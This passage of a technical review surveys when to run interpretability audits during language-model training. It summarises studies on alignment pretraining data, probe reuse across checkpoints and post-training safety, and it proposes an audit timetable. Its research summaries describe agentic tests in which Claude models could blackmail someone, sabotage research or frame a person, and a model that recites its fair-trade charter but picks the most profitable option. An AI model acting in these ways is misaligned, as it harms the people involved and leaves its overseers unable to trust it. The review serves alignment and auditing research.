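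The table combines this schedule, assuming a linear decay, with the scores that the paper does list.

| Safety data enter | Tokens after entry | Share of summed learning rate after entry | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 billion | 100% | 37.2 | 12.7 |
| After 20% | 480 billion | 79% | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| After 60% | 240 billion | 37% | 35.6 | 5.8 |
| Never | 0 | 0% | 36.1 | 6.0 |

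The 0% model answered about twice as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the 60% model. It may therefore separate harmful text better partly because it has more general knowledge, or because it was trained on more text about dangerous subjects.

These runs don't test what happens when safety data first appears during annealing, because the latest start came long before the learning rate decay. They also can't separate the effects of early exposure from those of long exposure, because all three models with safety data kept training on that data to the end. A better test would give each run the same safety documents in a short window at a different point, and add a branch with a constant learning rate for any window that covered the decay.

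### Alignment documents throughout pretraining or only near the end

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a late data mix. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on another 50 billion tokens. Some runs also included synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and act well. Other runs used documents in which the AI acts badly.

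To measure the effect, they wrote 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

The team placed the documents throughout both stages, only in mid-training, or only in an extra 1-billion-token stage at the end, where they made up half the text. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions with matching documents. The last column shows the results when the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

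| Placement of documents about good behaviour | Document tokens | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Adding the safety data late was more than enough for the base models. On questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 39.6% to 4.3% with the data only in mid-training and to 0.6% with it only in the final stage, so the models hadn't just memorised answers.

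The result is less clear after post-training. Tice and colleagues say that late placement captures most of the benefit, but the mid-training documents gave only about half the reduction of documents placed throughout when the instruction was absent (10.7 points against 21.7), and about four fifths when it was present. The final-stage documents did nearly as well as those placed throughout, with or without the instruction, using an eleventh of the tokens.

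These differences come mainly from the data rather than from learning rate decay, because the learning rate schedules matched within each placement. In the extra final stage, for example, documents about bad behaviour raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices to 73.5%, compared with 0.9% for documents about good behaviour.

Comparing placements is harder. In both mid-training and the final stage, the learning rate warmed up to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell to zero on a cosine schedule. The average rate was the same, so if only the summed size of the updates mattered, half a billion document tokens should have had the same total effect in either stage. The effect was larger in the final stage, perhaps because the documents came last or because they filled half of each batch instead of 1%. Because the learning rate was warmed up again for the final stage, the late documents entered at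 a high rate, and the result may not hold for documents added near the end of a decay.

The model trained on safety documents throughout saw the same half billion tokens of them in mid-training as the mid-training-only model, plus 5 billion tokens earlier, so comparing the two shows the effect of the earlier documents. These slightly raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices but cut the assistant's from 24.2% to 13.2%. They seem to have helped the documents' effect last through post-training. The team trained each model only once and also reshuffled the data order, so the result needs replicating.

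After post-training, the model that had seen documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model with no synthetic documents and about 45% for the model given the bad-behaviour documents late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the model may need a clear representation of misaligned choices before post-training can teach it to avoid them. This would fit Sam and colleagues' finding that models trained only on safe text were the least safe.

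Tice and colleagues didn't measure activations, but they have released the models, so researchers could test this explanation by fitting probes that distinguish aligned from misaligned actions. They could then compare the models trained on the documents throughout pretraining with those trained on them late. If the explanation is right, the probes should perform better in the first group for both kinds of document.

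The team also tracked behaviour during mid-training, which lasted about 12,000 steps, by saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Models usually came close to their final rate of misaligned choices early in this stage. At the first checkpoint, the learning rate was still about 93% of its mid-training peak, so much of the change probably didn't depend on annealing.

### Training that carries over to unlike situations

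Multiple-choice questions resemble Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents fairly closely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether later alignment training at Anthropic changed behaviour in situations much less like the training data. In their tests, a Claude model acts as an autonomous agent that can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal.

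Claude Sonnet 4 was first fine-tuned on about 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

Training on conversations about other people's dilemmas worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a user asks for advice about a difficult situation, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The assistant isn't an agent and faces no dilemma of its own. In a broader automated audit, the resulting model also did better than those trained on the test-like scenarios. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution, the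 rate was 19%.

In another experiment, closer to mid-training, the team trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories about well-behaved AIs or other characters, and neither worked nearly as well as the documents written for their test situations. They suggest that this is because stories use many tokens on plot, or because a model with 6.9 billion weights can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes choice. Their results may be compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who used larger production models and stories that described a character's reasons.

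Kutasov and colleagues measured only behaviour. They counted actions, graded answers and ran automated audits, but they didn't fit probes or compare directions before and after training. They also say they can't fully explain why the methods work. The advice data might have changed how the model represents harm, or only how it acts on a representation it already had. The study doesn't compare the same documents at different points in pretraining, so it shows that the effects of late training can carry over widely, but not that late is better than early.

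OpenAI reports similar behavioural evidence for reinforcement learning. Rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations raised scores above those of an equal-compute baseline on over 80% of the 50-plus benchmarks tested, all outside the training data.

### When later training conflicts with the documents

The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents about different values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of cheese preferences. Each model applied the values from its own documents to other subjects, such as art and transport.

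Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a little conflicting fine-tuning data can undo the effect of alignment midtraining. They mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of fair principles. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that put profit first lowered this to 13%.

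Benign fine-tuning did much less damage in Tice and colleagues' work. They trained their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. The content of later training therefore seems to matter more than its length.

The charter documents also had only a modest effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of those examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed the omitted clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the team replaced the mid-training examples of those clauses with descriptions of them.

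The model that now put profit first still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the most profitable ship. A probe could probably find the charter in such a model's activations and still fail to predict which ship the model would choose.

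## When to run an interpretability audit

In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 fine-tuning examples turned a model that followed its charter into one that put profit first. An audit right after mid-training would have been too early to catch this change. An audit of the finished assistant could have caught it, but only after the developer had run every stage of training. Auditing earlier leaves more time for correction, but the weights examined are less like the ones people will use.

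| Checkpoint | What an audit can find | What may change afterwards | What developers can still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate phase | Whether a concept is readable yet, and whether a measure is getting worse | Noise, factual knowledge, the directions themselves | The main data mix, the training objective, the late mix |
| Just before decay | A baseline for the late phase | Probe accuracy, sharpness, the response to fine-tuning | The late mix and the length of the decay |
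| After decay on the old data | The effect of decay and a little more training | Anything the late mix or post-training affects | The late mix, if the decay ran in a side branch |
| After mid-training | What the base model represents before it becomes an assistant | Directions near the answer, refusals, preferences | Mid-training itself, which costs far less than pretraining |
| After each post-training stage | Which stage introduced a change | Anything the later stages affect | That stage's examples or rewards |
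| Deployed weights | Properties of the model people use | Users' own fine-tuning and rounding | Release conditions, monitoring, further post-training |

OLMo 3's cosine schedule has no constant phase, so the closest equivalent to "just before decay" is the last checkpoint before mid-training. For open models, the mid-trained weights are also deployed, because other developers download them and build on them.

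### Steerling-8B, measured every 50 billion tokens

Regular measurement can reveal problems unrelated to annealing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. They inserted a module between the main network and the output, with 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones that the model learns itself. They pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then mid-trained it on 150 billion tokens while the rate fell to zero.

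Every 50 billion tokens during pretraining, the team saved a checkpoint and ran five benchmarks and four interpretability measures.

| Measure | What it tracks | End of pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in predicting which named concepts a passage contains | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the prediction that passes through the concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 |
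| Concept independence loss | Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Known concept alignment | Another model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's top tokens fit its name | 3.730 | 3.770 |

Concept independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. The learning rate was constant, so decay can't have caused the rise. Madsen and colleagues attribute it to two other schedules, which gradually masked more of the text and gave the model less help from correct concept labels. Their evidence is mainly that the timing matches. The problem had not appeared in small trial runs, so only measurements on the full run could have revealed it.

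The team noticed the rise during training, along with falling scores on two benchmarks, but expected some of these problems to correct themselves and continued to the planned end. It found the model's weakness in mathematics and code only after pretraining, when it could no longer change the pretraining mix, because the regular benchmarks didn't cover those skills. A late checkpoint also responded poorly to steering, which failed to activate some less common concepts at any strength the team tried.

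Mid-training partly repaired the overlap between concepts, but the data, learning rate, masking, loss function and concept module all changed at that point, so it is unclear which change helped. The evidence on steering is a little clearer. In a trial on 10 billion tokens, mid-training without steering practice raised the score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.21 out of 2. Adding short phases of steering practice raised it only to 1.24, but improved the quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14. A steering test on the last pretraining checkpoint would therefore have underestimated how well the mid-trained model could be steered.

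### Reusing a probe on later checkpoints

Fitting a probe requires labelled examples, so reusing one probe throughout training would save auditors work. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested such reuse in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, using probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Their best probe is a small neural network that takes the activations at every layer as input. The table gives its average AUROC on later checkpoints.

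| Model and test checkpoint | Probe trained early | Probe trained on the test checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, step 1.4 million | 0.741 (from step 200,000) | 0.771 |
| Apertus 8B, step 2.627 million | 0.743 (from step 400,000) | 0.786 |

The OLMo 3 result covers most of pretraining but not mid-training. The Apertus result extends to the final checkpoint, where the old probe kept much of its accuracy after the learning rate had decayed.

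At the final checkpoint, the early Apertus probe also predicted success rates less accurately than a new probe, with a mean squared error of 0.138 compared with 0.109. An auditor who raises an alarm when a probe's score passes a fixed threshold would therefore need to reset the threshold, even if the probe's ranking still held.

The team concludes that the relation between activations and success is an "invariant property" of the architecture, but the evidence doesn't support this because each comparison stays within one training run. A probe could also transfer by recognising difficult questions, since a question that is hard at step 200,000 is often still hard at the end. One of the team's own tests fits that explanation. Adding noise to OLMo 3's weights cut its actual average score from 0.498 to 0.292, while the predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third as much.

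The type of probe matters too. A second kind, which learns small adjustments to the model's weights, reached 0.674 at step 200,000 but only 0.583 at step 1.4 million. Ordinary linear probes averaged 0.58 on the one checkpoint where all the methods were compared. These results are encouraging for monitoring capabilities with little compute, but they provide little evidence about whether an old truth or harmfulness direction would still work.

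Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied transfer between base models and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock fitted linear probes both to the tokens of the text and to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The study measures accuracy by

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance. If a probe's d′ falls from 2.5 to 1.2, its AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.80.

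At the text tokens, moving a probe between the base and final models lowered its d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Most probes on the longer texts were already at the highest d′ that the sample allowed, which may have hidden larger losses. Short chat messages left room for a larger drop, but the largest was 0.16. At the last token the loss grew with depth, and in the upper third of the network it averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 on the three sets of texts.

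New probes at the last token could still recover the information, but in four of the six model families they performed worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. Post-training had therefore rotated the directions at that position and sometimes weakened them. Laubrock rescaled each model's activations separately before testing transfer, so an auditor who applied an old probe without rescaling could see a larger drop in performance.

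Wu and Wei's truth probes read a token near the position where Laubrock found the larger losses, so auditors should refit such probes after post-training. Probes on the text itself seem safer to reuse, but Laubrock's base models had already finished pretraining, so the results don't show whether a probe fitted before annealing still works afterward.

### Previewing the annealed model

Developers can also audit an approximation of the annealed model before they commit to the real anneal. One way is to create a decay branch by copying a checkpoint from the main run and training the copy while its learning rate falls to zero. The main run continues unchanged.

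In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) ran three learning rate decay branches while pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Japanese model with a WSD schedule. The branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and the third became the finished checkpoint for that phase. Each decay lasted 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens (2% of the model's pretraining). Benchmark scores rose quickly once each decay began.

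This design would suit probes well because the first branch and the main run both had checkpoints at 2.1 trillion tokens, trained on the same corpus. The main run's learning rate was still constant at that point, so a difference in probe error between the two would come from the learning rate. Repeating the comparison at 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens would show whether the effect of decay depends on how far training has progressed.

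The other way is to average several checkpoints, which removes much of the same noise without extra training. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated OLMo 3 32B this way during pretraining. But averaging can't show what a new data mix will do. It may also overstate a model's robustness, since averaged models tend to be less fragile than decayed ones.

The support for both methods comes from loss and benchmark scores. Neither has an established record of predicting the probes, directions or circuits of a finished model. The closest evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues, who measured smaller versions of Steerling before and after the final decay. Three of the four interpretability measures barely changed, but the fourth, concept independence loss, fell to between a third and a tenth of its earlier value.

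Readings of that measure taken before the decay were also poor guides to larger models. Compute explained about 14% of the variation in them, compared with about 80% after the decay. The decay phase also limited how many concepts could be active and stopped giving the model correct labels, so the learning rate may not be responsible for the difference. Still, measures taken before the last phase may not all be equally reliable guides to the results after it. A decay branch should include all the changes planned for the real decay phase.

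### Why an audit of the base model is not enough

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures how often OLMo 3 7B gives unsafe answers at successive stages of post-training. It tests both the ordinary assistant (Instruct) and the version that reasons before it answers (Think) on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

| Version and test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
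|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

Training on pairs of better and worse answers, which took place between the last two columns, raised the unsafe rate in both versions. A developer who tested only the final Instruct model would see a large improvement over the base model but miss this partial reversal. These results measure behaviour, and each stage had its own data and objective, so they don't show what changed inside the model. But they do give auditors a reason to save and compare checkpoints from every stage.

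Supervised fine-tuning deserves the closest attention. It produced the largest shift in OLMo 3's harmfulness directions, and Laubrock found that most changes in authorship judgments also appeared at this stage. On textbook summaries, the d′ of OLMo 2 7B's own answers fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after fine-tuning, then stayed near that level. A negative d′ means the model tended to rate human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

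Laubrock then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without 1,994 added authorship judgments about news articles. Correctly labelled judgments improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. Probe results at the text tokens changed little, so an auditor who read only those tokens could have missed the change in the model's answers.

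An audit of a base model can be too pessimistic about how the post-trained model will behave, as well as too optimistic. Several base models did poorly when asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, even though probes could read the answer almost perfectly. Post-training largely fixed the models' answers.

Testing the final weights may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole task sequences before restoring limited access. An interpretability audit on short prompts could also miss problems, since some internal states may arise only after hours of work.

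### Studying training or only the released model

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers rely too much on repairing finished models. They say a science of AI should explain why training produces a behaviour, and they propose three tests of progress: whether researchers can predict a property before the run ends, intervene while training continues, and design a run that reliably produces the property.

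The practical case for auditing during training is that some problems are easier to prevent than to remove. If a model begins to memorise private text, developers can change the data before it memorises more. In earlier work on Pythia, a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted its final memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did. Another reason to audit early is that safety fine-tuning is brittle.

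Someone who has to approve a release could argue that only the deployed weights matter, because users never interact with a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining. A clean audit of that checkpoint also guarantees nothing about the assistant after annealing, fine-tuning, merging and rounding. The earliest evil vectors from OLMo 3 had almost no effect on the finished assistant, which supports this view. An auditor with a small budget and a release deadline should start with the final weights.

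But the reply applies only to the decision about release. It doesn't help developers choose a data mix or trace a fault to the stage that caused it. A developer would want to find problems like Steerling's overlapping concepts and weak mathematics while most of the token budget remains. An early audit can justify changing the run, but developers still need to audit the released model.

### A proposed timetable for an OLMo 3-like run

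The timetable below is a proposal, not an established standard. It assumes the same stages and token counts as OLMo 3 7B.

A light audit would apply the old probes and fit new ones on a fixed set of prompts, using activations from both the text tokens and the last token before the answer. The prompts should include matched pairs, so that the answer can't be predicted from wording alone. A full audit would add steering, with steering vectors scaled to the activations, and an analysis of sparse features or circuits for the most important behaviours.

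| Point in the run | Audit | Possible response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 25% and 50% of pretraining | Light | Change the main data mix |
| 75% of pretraining | Light, plus two decay branches of 10 billion tokens | Change the planned late mix or decay |
| End of pretraining | Full, as a baseline | Delay mid-training and investigate |
| Mid-training, after 1,000 steps and halfway | Light | Stop and revise the mix |
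| End of mid-training | Full | Repeat mid-training |
| End of the long-context stage | Light, with long documents added | Repeat the stage |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Full, with every probe refitted | Revise the examples |
| After preference training | Light, plus behavioural tests | Return to the previous stage |
| Several points in reinforcement learning, and its end | Light, plus behavioural tests | Change the rewards or return to an earlier checkpoint |
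| Exact weights for release | Full, after any merging and rounding, with the real system prompt and some long tasks | Postpone or restrict the release |

The first audit is at 6% because harmfulness directions from about that point onward carried over to OLMo 3's post-trained models. By the audit 1,000 steps into mid-training, the learning rate has risen again, but the model has seen only about 2 billion tokens of the new mix. A large change by then would point to the higher learning rate or a quick reaction to the new data rather than the later decay.

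Both decay branches would copy the rise and fall of the mid-training learning rate in a tenth of the steps. One would keep the pretraining data and the other would use the planned late mix, so any difference between them would come from the data. Together they would use 20 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the pretraining budget. Each branch's learning rate, summed over its steps, would also be a tenth of the real stage's, so the branches would probably show smaller changes than full mid-training. Repeating all of mid-training would use about 1.7% as many tokens as pretraining, so the audit at the end of that stage is worth acting on.

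The team should decide in advance what result would make it intervene, since Steerling's developers saw their warning signs and carried on. It might investigate whenever a new probe's error rises by at least 20% and stays up at the next checkpoint. A rise in the error for harmful intent from 0.10 to 0.13 and then 0.14 would meet this threshold, but the small rise in OLMo 3 7B's truth-probe error during the long-context stage would not. The 20% is only an example, and a team could set a better figure by repeating one short branch with the data in a different order and measuring how much the error varies by chance.

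Auditors should also withhold some prompts and probes from the people who choose the training data. If developers adjust the mix until a probe gives a good result, that probe no longer provides independent evidence. The withheld prompts and probes, first used on the release weights, would show whether the improvement extends beyond the measurements that guided the run.
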